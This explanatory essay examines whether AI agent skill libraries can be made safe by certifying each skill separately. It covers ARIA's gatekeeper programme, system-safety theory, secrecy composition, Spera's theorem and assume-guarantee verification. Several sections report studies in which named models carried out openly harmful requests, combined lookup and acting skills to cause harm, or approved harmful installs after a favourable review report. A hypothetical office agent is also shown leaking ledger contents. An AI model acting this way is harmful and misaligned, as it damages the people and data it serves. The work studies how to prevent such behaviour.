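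The complexity of the world hardly affects a library's certificates. For example, the contract for `send_message` ends when the recipient has the message, so its proof needs no model of what the recipient does next. Certificates for skills are easier to obtain partly because they leave out the effects that people worry about most.

Missing data is also less of a problem. `pay` doesn't need a complete description of the company, because it can look up the balance and the invoice before it starts. Robots have to infer from cameras and touch whether a precondition holds, which is harder.

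A digital signature can tie a proof to the exact files of a software skill, which addresses much of Dickson's worry about identity. It helps less when a skill calls a service on someone else's computer. For such cases, Ammann proposes combining cryptographic authentication with tamper-resistant hardware.

Proofs can go out of date under both approaches. If the bank starts to settle payments overnight instead of immediately, the postcondition of `pay` becomes false even though nobody has changed the skill. With a single world model, somebody has to correct one description of the bank and rerun the proofs. In a library, the contracts of `pay` and a dozen other skills may contain the same assumption about the bank, and somebody has to find every copy. However, one mistake in the single model undermines every certificate that relies on it.

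### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's £59 million programme began as an attempt to demonstrate the whole framework. Dalrymple, its first director, planned a *gatekeeper*, an AI system that would predict the consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. The most capable AI models would help experts write world models, search for proofs and turn a powerful model into a network that is easier to verify. Teams of people would audit the world models, because every certificate would depend on them. The programme had separate tracks for modelling tools, machine learning and applications such as balancing the electricity grid.

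The plan also depended on the hope that AI developers would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In Dalrymple's simplified model of competition between developers, they could rationally agree to this only if the route took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way.

ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work, and called for proposals in June 2025. It cancelled the track that November, close to the application deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that several successive models had exceeded his expectations. He now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without ARIA's money, and thought the programme would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants.

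ARIA then dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that the programme had assumed high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that ARIA concluded rapid progress had proved this wrong. This reason is more troubling for the framework, because a gatekeeper can restrain only the AI that people choose to put behind it.

Ammann took over as director, and in her thesis of May 2026 she gave up on winning international agreement about gatekeepers in time and turned to making society more resilient. She also moved the £18 million into tools meant to let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs. She expects the trusted base to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as this work speeds up, so the programme is also funding ways for people to examine those closely.

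Cybersecurity comes first, partly because it has a precedent. In HACMS, a US defence research programme, formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. But the effort of proof grows steeply with the size of the system, and Ammann hopes AI will change this. By November 2026 ARIA was putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

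None of this shows that gatekeepers fail. ARIA cancelled the track that was supposed to show, in simulation, that a learned controller with proved limits could outperform uncertified ones on a complex system, so that claim has yet to be tested.

The change of direction brings ARIA much closer to a library of certified parts. ARIA is currently calling for software components whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs under clearly stated assumptions about attackers. A separate team then tries to break each component. Omohundro expects that for some time engineers will have to combine components with proven properties in unproven ways. He regards anything unproven in such a system as a potential vulnerability.

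## The case that safety does not compose

Many safety engineers go further than Omohundro and hold that even the best evidence about components can never show that the whole is safe. According to *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 1*, from the assurance company DNV, components do not have a property called safety, because safety arises from how they interact. If that is right, five perfect certificates for the office agent's skills would not show whether the agent is safe.

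### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued since the 1990s that safety does not compose. In her book *Engineering a Safer World*, which *System safety engineering* (2014) discusses, she writes that "safety is a system property, not a component property". On her account, accidents in complex systems seldom come from one broken part, but from several events together and from unintended interactions between parts. She applied this to software in a 1995 article, which *Safety as a System Property* (2009) recommends to everyone working in clinical safety. A program that matches its specification can still be unsafe, because components that each behave as specified can together create a hazard.

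The office agent can have such an accident with two certified skills. Suppose a supplier asks why a payment is late. The agent calls `read_ledger`, pastes a page of the ledger into its reply, and calls `send_message`. Both skills meet their contracts, because `read_ledger` returns the contents without changing anything and `send_message` delivers the message to someone in the contact list. But the agent has broken the rule that ledger contents never leave the company.

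Leveson and her colleagues also argue that reliability and safety are different. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that employees can do their jobs very reliably and still compromise safety if the jobs serve some other goal. Adding safety parts can also make a system less safe. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

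The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded from cases like this that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts depend closely on one another and interact in ways nobody can foresee. He thought people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic. Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic, because designers can reduce the interactions. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided it into sectors and phases of flight, limited what passes between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time.

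The system-safety position therefore leaves more room for separate checking than its slogans suggest. An air traffic controller can manage one sector without considering the others, but only because somebody had already limited the interactions between sectors, which nobody could have decided how to do by studying one sector alone.

### Two secure systems that leak when connected

Accident reports can show that safe parts sometimes make an unsafe system, but not exactly when this happens. Computer security has a precise example. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) examines what happens to a secrecy guarantee when two systems that both have it are connected.

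The guarantee was *non-interference*. A system has it if deleting every secret input from a run would leave the public outputs unchanged. This is stricter than a ban on copying ledger text. If the wording of the agent's reminders to one supplier depended on whether the company had paid another, the first supplier could learn something about the ledger without seeing any of it. Non-interference is also not a safety property as Alpern and Schneider defined the term, because finding a violation requires comparing a run with what would have happened without the secret inputs, and a single run doesn't show that.

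That definition works only if the inputs determine the outputs. For systems that can respond to the same inputs in several ways, researchers used a looser version, in which whatever the public sees must be compatible with every sequence of secret inputs. In *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, a report that McCullough co-wrote, Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996) work through an example of two machines that each pass this test.

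Machine A counts the secret messages it receives and sends. It can send secret messages at any time. At some point it gives a public "stop" signal, then announces whether its count was odd or even. The announcement reveals nothing, because A could always have sent one more message and changed the answer. Machine B does the same, except that it waits for the stop signal instead of giving it.

Now suppose we connect them, so that each machine's own secret messages go to the other and A's signal stops both counts. If they exchange three messages and no secret message arrives from outside, both machines count three and announce "odd". If one secret message also reaches A from outside, A counts four and announces "even" while B still announces "odd", so anyone who compares the announcements knows that a secret message came in. The extra messages hid the count when each machine stood alone, but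 the connected machines both count the same extra messages, which cancel out when the announcements are compared.

McCullough's remedy was a stronger property, *restrictiveness*. Secret inputs must not change the part of a machine's state that affects its public behaviour, so the machine must respond to a public signal the same way whether or not a secret message came just before it. B fails this test because a secret message just before "stop" changes its announcement. In *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, McCullough (1990) showed that connecting restrictive systems produces another restrictive system.

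The problem is therefore narrower than "security does not compose". Brackin and colleagues note that non-interference and restrictiveness are the same property for the fully predictable machines of the original definition, so non-interference does compose for them. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) later proved McCullough's conjecture that non-interference survives any connection without feedback, and gave a way of connecting systems that preserves it even with feedback. An agent built on a language model is neither fully predictable nor free of feedback, because the model may answer the same prompt differently each time and reads the output of each skill before it chooses the next call.

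A system can be restrictive even if some of its components are unverified and malicious. In the scheme that Brackin and colleagues describe, this holds as long as every component either is proved restrictive or has a secrecy level, receives nothing above that level and sends nothing below it. A skill library needs this sort of guarantee, because each part can be approved separately. In the office, a model that may read the ledger could write only to staff who may see the ledger. But the agent could then no longer answer a supplier's question about a late payment.

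### Spera's theorem

In March 2026, *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) restated the problem for AI agents. It represents everything an agent can do or obtain as a set of *capabilities*. Metere uses the word more strictly, for a list of permitted effects. Rules connect the capabilities. Each rule has a set of inputs and a set of outputs, and it applies only when the agent has all of the inputs.

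The example of the late payment needs three capabilities and one rule:

- L: having the ledger contents
- M: being able to message suppliers
- X: ledger contents outside the company, which is forbidden
- the rule {L, M} → {X}

Spera defines the *closure* of a starting set as everything an agent can reach from it. The closure is found by adding to the set the outputs of every rule whose inputs are all present, and repeating until nothing changes. Spera counts a set as safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

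`read_ledger` supplies L. The rule also needs M, so it does not fire, and the closure of {L} is {L}. Likewise, `send_message` supplies M, and the closure of {M} is {M}. Both sets are safe. An agent with both skills starts from {L, M}, so the rule fires and the closure is {L, M, X}, which is unsafe. This proves that two safe sets can combine into an unsafe one.

Spera's example is as small as possible, and the failure depends on the rule having two inputs. If every rule had only one input, anything reachable from the combined set would already be reachable from one of its parts, so checking each part separately would be enough.

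Rules with several inputs also make a skill library worth having. In Spera's illustration, an agent that books a trip to Paris starts with only the ability to understand the request and access to the customer's profile. Five rounds of applying the rules give it ten more capabilities, including a discounted package that becomes possible only once it can book the flight and the hotel and arrange insurance. People who hope that certified skills will do jobs nobody planned for are relying on combinations to produce things that no single skill can, so they need a separate reason to think that those things will be harmless.

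Spera overstates the result in concluding that an architecture which validates components individually has no formal guarantee about the whole, however carefully people design the components. McCullough's restrictiveness is a counterexample, and Spera's own model allows another. Suppose the company forbids L as well as X. The only rule that produces anything on this longer list needs L, which is itself on the list. Skills that individually have nothing on the list can therefore never reach anything on it together, so the company can check each skill alone. The theorem rules out relying on the check "this skill cannot reach a forbidden result by itself", but it does not rule out stricter checks. Those checks restrict what agents can do, and in this case no agent may read the ledger.

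Spera concedes that the mathematics is old. The if-then rules that logicians worked with in the 1970s behave the same way, and security researchers have studied combinations of harmless privileges for decades. Spera claims novelty for applying the mathematics to agents whose capabilities keep growing, and for the tools that compute what a given agent can reach.

### The cost of checking the whole set

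Those tools matter more to a skill library than the theorem does. The checker gives each rule a counter, set to the number of inputs the rule needs. Whenever the agent gains a capability, the checker lowers the counter by one for each rule that uses it. When a counter reaches zero, the agent gains that rule's outputs. The work is at most proportional to n + m·k, where n is the number of capabilities, m the number of rules and k the largest number of inputs in any rule. For 1,000 capabilities and 10,000 rules with up to five inputs each, that is about 51,000 steps, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second.

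In this model, removing capabilities from a safe set never makes it unsafe. If the office agent's whole set of skills passes one check, every selection from those skills passes too, in any order, including all of the nearly ten million sequences of ten calls. The theorem therefore implies that certifying each skill separately cannot replace checking the whole set, but that check takes little computation.

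In a follow-up, Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, translated the model into Datalog, a logic language that database researchers have used for decades. In that notation the office example reads:

has(L) ∧ has(M) ⇒ has(X)

has(X) ⇒ forbidden

The program starts from facts such as has(L) and derives everything that follows from them. The theorem holds because the program derives "forbidden" from has(L) and has(M) together but from neither alone. Spera proves that the two forms match exactly, so database methods also apply. One updates the answer after a change without starting again. Another records the chain of rules behind each conclusion, which gives an auditor a short certificate to replay.

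All of this assumes that the list of rules is complete. If the list omitted {L, M} → {X}, the checker would still pass the agent. The list is therefore part of the trusted base, and the larger the library, the more ways its capabilities can combine to produce something the list leaves out.

The model is also too simple to represent most of what the office agent must not do. Its capabilities are permanent, so an agent never uses one up. It has no amounts, so it can't represent the rule that the balance stays above zero, and no counting, so it can't represent the rule against paying twice. The leak between McCullough's two machines would not appear in it either, because that leak depends on whether a count is odd. Adding a capability can never make a set safer, so a skill that strips ledger figures out of messages could not make an unsafe set safe unless someone rewrote the rules to account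 for it.

Spera examined 900 recorded task runs from two public collections to see whether rules with several inputs matter in practice. In 42.6% of the runs, at least one step needed several inputs at once. This suggests that the theorem's condition is common, but the figure does not measure harm, because it would also count ordinary steps such as booking a flight that requires both a price and a visa check. A single team labelled both collections using one rule, and the planned repeat on two more collections was still pending.

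### How many pairs of skills are risky?

A registry of real skills gives a better idea of how often capabilities that could cause harm together are found together. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) applied their measurement framework, SkillReact, to ClawHub, a public registry from which people install skills for their agents. They downloaded 1,520 skills, a little under a third of the entries they tried to fetch. A scanner searched each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over a network or using credentials, and compared the results with ten forbidden combinations.

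More than half of the skills, 869, each had a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs. In 47,075 of these pairs, or 22.25%, the two skills together had a forbidden combination that neither had alone. Of those 47,075 pairs, 72% combined a skill that reads files with a skill that sends data out, as in the office example.

The 22.25% is an estimate of how often the scanner raises an alarm, and the scanner is crude. It matches words as well as code, so the phrase "no API keys needed" can count as a sign that a skill handles credentials. When Wang and colleagues had a language model relabel 50 skills, its file-reading labels agreed with the scanner's hardly more often than chance, and most of the alarms depend on those labels.

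They therefore audited 200 alarms, 20 for each forbidden combination. An alarm is one pair matched with one combination, and a pair can match several. Two language models judged each alarm, and then a person who could see their verdicts made the final decision. The audit upheld 18.2% of alarms, weighted by how common each combination is, with a 95% interval from 11% to 27%. For the most common combination it upheld only 2 of 20, so the overall figure depends heavily on a handful of judgements. The person never overruled the two models when they agreed. Either the models were very good, or seeing their answers first influenced the person, and Wang and colleagues admit they can't tell how much.

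The 18.2% is a share of alarms, not of skills or pairs. Wang and colleagues multiplied it by 22.25% to estimate the share of pairs, which gives about 4%. This assumes that the alarms for any one pair are either all real or all false. Without that assumption, the same audit implies at most 6.8% of pairs.

At a rate of 4%, someone who installed ten of the 651 skills at random would have 45 pairs, of which nearly two on average would be risky. People don't choose skills at random, though, and many will also install some of the 869 skills that failed alone. "Risky" here means that both capabilities are real and harm is plausible, not that anyone has come to harm. The audit did not cover dangerous combinations outside its list of ten.

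### Whether models act on the risk

An agent can have the means to do harm and never use them. To test this, Wang and colleagues showed each model the text of the same three real pairs of skills and made the same outright request for a harmful action. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the commands for the whole action in all nine trials. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the opening step in eight trials and refused in the other, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. The researchers did not measure whether the commands caused damage. They also tested six models from other companies, scoring written answers instead of commands, and those models complied fully in between one and nine of nine trials.

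A control experiment also tested the six models from other companies, changing only the skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 11 of 18 with the risky pair, so the risky pair did not make them more likely to comply. These trials estimate how readily a model obeys an openly harmful request, which depends far more on the choice of model than on the skills. We can learn little from them about the office agent, whose manager would never ask for a leak.

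Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) came closer to that case in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*. For one test, they built 150 situations in a simulated environment, each with a skill that only looks things up and a skill that acts, for example by changing permissions or network settings. In the "ordinary wording" condition, the instructions described a normal task and did not tell the model to connect the two skills in a harmful way. Nine models attempted every situation, normally five times per condition. The researchers counted an outcome as harmful only if the acting skill changed the same thing that the lookup skill had found.

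| Skills available | Average harmful outcomes | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither skill (control) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Lookup skill only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Acting skill only | 1.4% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Both, ordinary wording | 33.6% | 0% | 91.5% |
| Both, with the steps spelled out | 35.9% | 0.7% | 92.5% |

The gap between 1.4% and 34% is less surprising than it looks, because a harmful outcome required one skill to find something and the other to act on it. A model with only one of the skills could hardly produce such an outcome in these situations. The low figures confirm that Xie and colleagues built the situations as intended, but they don't show that single skills are safe in general.

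The 34% estimates how often these nine models, taken together, caused harm with a combination of skills when the researchers had made sure that harm was possible. It isn't a rate for everyday use, and multiplying it by the 4% of ClawHub pairs that were risky would be a mistake, because the skills and situations were different. The average also describes none of the models well. With ordinary wording, Claude Opus 4.5 caused no harm and DeepSeek-V4 caused it in 91.5% of trials. GPT-5.4 caused it in 4.4% of trials and its successor GPT-5.5 in 48.1%, so a company that tested its set of skills with one model would have learned little about the next.

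Two other tests by Xie and colleagues are better evidence that combining skills itself does damage, because the harmful outcome was possible from the start. In one, five models had to decide whether to install something harmful, with 401 trials per model in each condition. On average, they went ahead in 1.1% of trials without this report and in 83.9% when a review skill had first given a favourable report. With the report, four of the five models exceeded 96%, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 25%. The review skill, like the zirconium in the Fermi reactor, was added for safety but made the harmful outcome more likely.

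The remaining test covered risky requests in areas such as finance, privacy and staffing. Ten models approved 15.7% of them when the surrounding text was unrelated, and 34.0% after an advisory report that did not give permission. Background information about the task, with no report, raised approvals to 27.0%, although two of the models became slightly more cautious.

These results are hard to address with contracts. The postcondition of a review skill can specify that the skill produces a report in a certain form, and perhaps that the report is accurate, but not what a model will conclude from reading it. The same limit applies to `read_ledger`, whose output enters the model's working text and may influence every later call.

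### Checking an installed set of skills

Wang and colleagues propose a check that runs whenever a skill is installed. It combines the new skill's capabilities with those of the installed skills and looks for forbidden combinations that were not there before. Any critical combination blocks the installation, and others trigger a warning to the user. On the full collection of 1,520 skills, the check took less than a millisecond per installation. It amounts to Spera's calculation with ten rules and has the same limits. It can find only the combinations on its list, and it depends on the scanner's labels being correct.

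Checking the pooled set is better than checking pairs of skills. The difference is small for these ten combinations, because every longer one contains one of the two-capability combinations, so any set that raises an alarm includes a single skill or a pair that would also raise one. But a library could easily have rules that need three inputs from three different skills, like the travel package in Spera's example, and checking pairs would miss those.

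For the office agent, the check would give a warning as soon as `read_ledger` and `send_message` were both present. The warning would be correct but would not help much, because the company needs both skills. The check can't distinguish a polite reminder to a supplier from a page of the accounts. If the audit is representative, most warnings of this type are false alarms, so people may soon ignore them, as Metere feared they would with approval requests.

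Another response, suggested by air traffic control, is to split the job between two agents. One could read the ledger and write only to staff, while the other wrote to suppliers and never saw the ledger. In Spera's model, this achieves nothing if the agents cooperate freely, because the model treats cooperating agents as if they had pooled all their capabilities. The split works only if the channel between them limits what they can share.

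That channel can't be completely closed, however, because the agent that writes to suppliers has to know how much the company owes each of them, and those amounts are in the ledger. The company would have one narrow exchange to examine instead of every combination of skills, but somebody would still have to decide what may pass through it.

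## Whether contracts avoid checking every combination

Spera's check covers every sequence of an agent's skills at once, but only because it treats capabilities as permanent. Money can be spent, so the company needs another way to show that no sequence of calls takes the balance below zero. Contracts can show this, and how much checking they save depends on whether the skills run one after another or at the same time.

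### Two explosions

Ten calls, each to one of five skills, can form 5^10, or 9,765,625, different sequences. With 100 skills there are 100^10, or 10^20, and trying all of those at a million sequences a second would take about three million years.

Skills that run at the same time cause a different problem, state explosion. Ten components with ten states each have only 100 states counted separately, but they have 10^10 joint states because any state of one can occur with any state of the others. This growth limits *model checking*, in which a program examines every state a system can reach and reports any that breaks a rule. At a million states a second, a model checker would finish ten components in under three hours. Twenty components would have 10^20 joint states and take about three million years.

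Checking every sequence is much easier to avoid. As long as skills run one at a time, longer sequences mostly lead to states that shorter ones already reach. An invoice is approved or not, paid or not, and archived or not, so it has at most eight states, however many calls the agent makes. A checker that tracks states can therefore ignore the sequences. The balance adds many more states, but a proof can cover them all at once.

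### One proof per skill

To prove that the balance never goes below zero, the company needs to show two things:

- The balance is at least zero on the first morning.
- If the balance is at least zero before a call to any one of the five skills, it is still at least zero afterwards.

`read_ledger`, `approve`, `archive` and `send_message` don't change the balance. `pay` requires the balance to be at least the amount due, so subtracting that amount can't make it negative. If a sequence ended with a negative balance, one of its calls would have been the first to make it negative, and the proof for that skill rules this out.

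In the best case for a verified skill library, then, five short proofs cover all 9,765,625 sequences of ten calls, and every sequence of any other length. A library of 100 skills needs 100 proofs to cover its 10^20 sequences of ten calls. The argument doesn't depend on who chose the sequence, so it holds even if the orchestrator chooses badly.

Contracts avoid checking every combination only under certain conditions. The contract for `pay` doesn't apply if the agent calls it when the balance is too low. To guard against such calls, `pay` must check the balance itself and refuse if there isn't enough money. Steps that aren't skills must also preserve the invariant. If the bank takes a monthly fee of €20 from an account holding €5, the balance goes negative even though every skill has satisfied its contract. Finally, each contract must hold on every call. If it holds only with some probability,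 the overall guarantee weakens with every extra step.

The rule against paying twice is harder to prove. The office agent does make at most one payment for each invoice, but a proof of this that looks at one step at a time fails. If an invoice had been paid once but was still recorded as unpaid, calling `pay` would make a second payment. The agent never reaches this state, but the rule doesn't exclude it. The company has to prove a stronger condition, which adds that every invoice with a payment is recorded as paid. `pay` preserves this condition as long as making the payment and marking the invoice happen together. A new skill that reopened paid invoices to correct typing mistakes would break it, even though the skill makes no payments.

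Lamport (1997), in *Composition*, gives a small example of the same difficulty. A clock that shows hours and minutes should also count as a clock that shows hours, but one natural way of writing the proof fails if the hour is 25. The prover must first show that the hour always lies between 1 and 12. This is an invariant of the clock, and Lamport, who developed much of the theory of concurrent programs, regards finding the right invariant as one of the hard parts of any such proof. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, explain that invariants get so complicated because each must stay true through every step of the entire system, and so must include details from every component.

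Lamport estimates that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the system's description. He compares a caching algorithm that takes 50 lines to describe with a protocol for a real computer that takes 1,900, and expects the protocol's proof to be about 1,500 times longer. On that estimate, separate proofs for ten 190-line descriptions would take a tenth of the work of a proof for one 1,900-line description. The saving shrinks if every skill has to preserve a long invariant that mentions what all the other skills do.

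The proof for `send_message` fails for the rule that ledger contents never leave the company, because the skill's contract allows the message to contain anything. The company would have to restrict the skill, for example to fixed reminders with a blank for the amount.

### A goal needs its own chain

Invariants show that an agent stays within the rules, but not that it completes its task. If the agent settles an invoice by running `approve`, then `pay`, then `archive`, each skill's precondition must be true when that skill starts.

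`approve` doesn't bring in the money that `pay` needs, so the assumption about the balance remains undischarged.

The company can move the assumption to the start of the chain. `approve` leaves the balance and the payment status alone, so if the invoice is unpaid and the balance covers it before `approve` runs, both are still true when `pay` starts. The whole chain then has a contract of its own:

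- **Precondition:** the invoice matches an order and is unpaid, and the balance is at least the amount due.
- **Postcondition:** the invoice is in the archive.

Whoever starts the chain now has to make sure there is enough money. Suppose the balance is €1,000 and the agent must settle two €600 invoices. Either chain could run first, but that would leave only €400, so the second would fail. Settling both requires a balance of at least €1,200. Neither chain's contract includes this precondition, so somebody has to work it out for the combined job.

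These checks take little compute. A plan with ten calls has ten preconditions, and a planner can test them before the agent starts, without testing the other 9,765,624 possible ten-call plans. Checking the 25 ordered pairs of the five skills in advance would not be enough, because a precondition may depend on several earlier steps. For example, knowing that `pay` can follow `approve` doesn't settle whether there is enough money after three other payments.

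If an agent must settle every invoice, the number of calls isn't known in advance, so the proof needs a quantity that falls with each round, such as the number of unsettled invoices. If new invoices arrive as fast as the agent settles them, that number never reaches zero and the agent can't finish, even though every handoff between skills works.

### Assumptions about the other components

When components run at the same time, one can change the state while another is still working, so a proof about either needs an assumption about what the other may do. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* uses such assumptions to prove a property of the whole system without examining every joint state. *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) gives its simplest rule. In this rule, ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that whenever component M is part of a system that satisfies assumption A,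 the system also has property P, and ∥ means "running together with".

1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩
3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩

If M₁ ensures P whenever A holds, and M₂ ensures A without assuming anything, then the two together ensure P without assuming anything, because M₂ discharges M₁'s assumption.

In the office, let M₁ be `pay`, let M₂ be the other four skills, and let P be the rule that the balance stays at or above zero. `pay` checks the balance and withdraws the money a moment later, so it needs the assumption that nothing else lowers the balance in between. The other four skills satisfy this assumption because they never change the balance, but a second copy of `pay` running at the same time would violate it.

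Replacing M₂ with A in the first line reduces the number of states to check. If M₁ and M₂ have a million states each, they can have up to 10^12 joint states. If A has three states, a model checker has to examine at most three million states for M₁ with A and three million for M₂ with A. If A is as complicated as M₂, there is no reduction.

In *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*, Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer showed how to compute a component's *weakest assumption*, which rules out only the environments in which the component would fail. In their example, a component always takes a lock before changing a shared variable. An ordinary model checker reports an error because another program might change the variable without taking the lock. Their method instead returns the condition that every other program must take the lock too. They also suggest using these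 assumptions as runtime monitors when the environment is unpredictable. This could help with a language-model orchestrator, for which nobody can write out an M₂ to check.

### When each component relies on the other

The simple rule applies when M₁ relies on M₂ but M₂ relies on nothing. Often the reliance is mutual, with each component keeping its guarantee as long as the other does. In ordinary logic, this does not prove that both guarantees hold, because "A if B" and "B if A" are both true when A and B are both false.

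*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) shows when the conclusion is safe, using an example with two variables, c and d, that both start at 0. One process keeps copying d into c, and the other keeps copying c into d.

Suppose the guarantees are "c is always 0" and "d is always 0". Each process meets its guarantee if the other does, and both guarantees are true. Now suppose they are "c eventually equals 1" and "d eventually equals 1". Each process still meets its guarantee if the other does, because it would copy the 1. But together they copy zeros back and forth forever, so both guarantees are false.

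"Always 0" is a safety property, so any violation happens at a particular step. Abadi and Lamport read a contract as a promise that if the assumption has held up to step n, the guarantee holds up to step n + 1. Both guarantees hold at the start. If both hold up to step n, then so do both assumptions, so both guarantees hold up to step n + 1. By induction, both guarantees hold forever.

"Eventually 1" is a liveness property, so a process never breaks it at any particular moment. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission". If a company pays only on delivery and its supplier ships only on payment, both can honour their contracts forever without any goods or money changing hands.

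Circular reasoning about safety can save work. In another of Abadi and Lamport's examples, two processes find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and the other subtracts a from b whenever b is larger. If a starts at 12 and b at 18, b drops to 6, then a drops to 6, and they stop at the right answer. In a more realistic version, the first process copies b and then uses the copy, so it needs the assumption that b doesn't change while a is larger. The other process changes b only when b is larger, and needs the matching assumption about a. Each detailed process can be proved correct alone, because the simple versions are enough to show that both assumptions hold.

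Abadi and Lamport credit Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy with the first theorem they know of that handles such circles. It covers the safety properties of processes that exchange messages. They credit Amir Pnueli with first writing the contracts in temporal logic. In 1983, Cliff Jones worked out a version for programs that share memory, in which each program's description lists the interference it can tolerate and the interference it may cause.

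Maier later proved that circular rules of this kind cannot be both sound (never proving anything false) and complete (able to prove everything true). Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that their circular rule avoids this limit because it uses extra assumptions that don't appear in its conclusion.

### Learning the assumption automatically

For a long time people had to write each assumption by hand, which kept the method from wide use. Păsăreanu and colleagues automated this step with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* reconstructs an unknown set of rules by testing examples and making guesses. Here it reconstructs the weakest assumption, and a model checker evaluates each test and guess.

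The running example has two components, Input and Output. Input takes in an item, sends it to Output and waits for an acknowledgement. Output waits for an item, outputs it and acknowledges it. The property to prove is that inputs and outputs alternate, starting with an input.

1. **Test short sequences.** For each short sequence of the events "send", "output" and "acknowledge", the model checker works out whether Input could break the property if the surroundings behaved that way. An output before anything has been sent breaks it, but a single send or acknowledgement does not. L* turns these results into a first guess, in which sends and acknowledgements may happen freely and outputs never happen.
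2. **Check that the guess is strict enough.** The checker runs Input with the guess and finds the sequence input, send, acknowledge, input, which has two inputs and no output. The guess should therefore have ruled out an acknowledgement right after the send.
3. **Revise the guess.** After more tests, L* produces a second guess. In essence, an item must be put out before it is acknowledged. The checker confirms that Input keeps the property under this assumption.
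4. **Check that the other component satisfies the guess.** Output does, so the pair has the property. The checker never had to examine Input and Output together.

If the last check fails, the checker replays the offending sequence against Input. If Input breaks the property, the method reports a real bug. Otherwise the guess was too strict, and L* loosens it. Păsăreanu and colleagues give an example with a different Output, which can accept several items before putting anything out. This Output can do send, send, output, which the second guess forbids, but Input never sends twice in a row. L* succeeds two guesses later.

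The method always ends with a proof or a real error if the components have finitely many states and the property is a safety property. Each guess has more states than the last, so if the weakest assumption has n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong guesses. The number of tests grows roughly with n². The method is therefore fast when a small assumption is enough.

The size of the assumption depends partly on which events it mentions. In an example with two clients sharing a server, an assumption that tracked all eight kinds of message between them had eight states. One that tracked only grants and cancellations had three, and was still enough to prove that the clients never use the shared resource at the same time. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore start with the events in the property being proved and add others only when needed to rule out a false alarm.

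### Does it beat checking the whole system?

Păsăreanu and colleagues tested their method on software for NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, in which several users compete for shared resources. They checked whether the rover could ever communicate and drive at the same time, which it must not do.

| Users | States in largest assumption | Time, component by component | Time, whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
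| 2 | 6 | 1.6 s | 0.02 s |
| 3 | 8 | 4.8 s | 0.1 s |
| 4 | 10 | 13.7 s | 1.5 s |
| 5 | 12 | 35.2 s | 27.7 s |
| 6 | 14 | 91.8 s | ran out of memory |

With six users, the component method succeeded where the whole-system check failed. But this was one of 16 comparisons, covering the rover, a model of a petrol station and a graphical user interface, and checking the whole system was faster in the other 15. The component method used less memory in seven of the 16, which matters because checks often run out of memory. It also benefited from work not counted in its times. The researchers chose the order of the components beforehand by generating every possible order, except when there were too many. However, they had deliberately chosen petrol-station and interface properties on which learning had done badly before.

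Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Breaking up is hard to do*, tested this more systematically. For a set of systems and properties, they tried every way of splitting each system into two parts, which for a system with ten modules means 511 splits. They used two verification tools and made the systems larger by adding repeated tasks, such as more customers at a petrol station. Assume-guarantee reasoning could handle larger systems than whole-system checking in only a few cases, and then only systems "a few sizes larger". They called the results discouraging.

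Cobleigh helped invent the learning method and is one of Păsăreanu's co-authors, so the result is hard to dismiss as a sceptic's. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe an earlier version of the study more favourably. They report that it covered four properties of the petrol station and nine of the interface, and that learning did better than whole-system checking on most of them. Both accounts may be true, since a method can save memory on a small system and still fail at nearly the same size as whole-system checking. The size at which it fails matters more for state explosion than the memory saved on small systems.

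The study covers one way of finding assumptions on a limited set of systems, and other researchers have had larger gains. Nam and Alur, in *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition*, automatically chose both the split and the assumptions. This cut time or memory by a factor of 100 or 1,000 in some cases, but did badly when the assumptions grew large. Giannakopoulou, in *Automating Compositional Verification*, describes a model of spacecraft docking software. A check of the whole system ran out of memory after more than 13 million states, while the component method finished in seconds and never examined more than 60,000 states at once. Giannakopoulou calls the approach "not a panacea" and says it performs well when the components share few events and need only small assumptions.

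Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) had reached a similar conclusion in *You assume, we guarantee*. They had hoped to break up large verification problems with assume-guarantee reasoning, but found that success depended critically on building suitable *abstraction modules*, simplified stand-ins for the other components, which they had to revise repeatedly. A good stand-in is simple but still accurate about the behaviour that matters, and finding one takes an understanding of the design.

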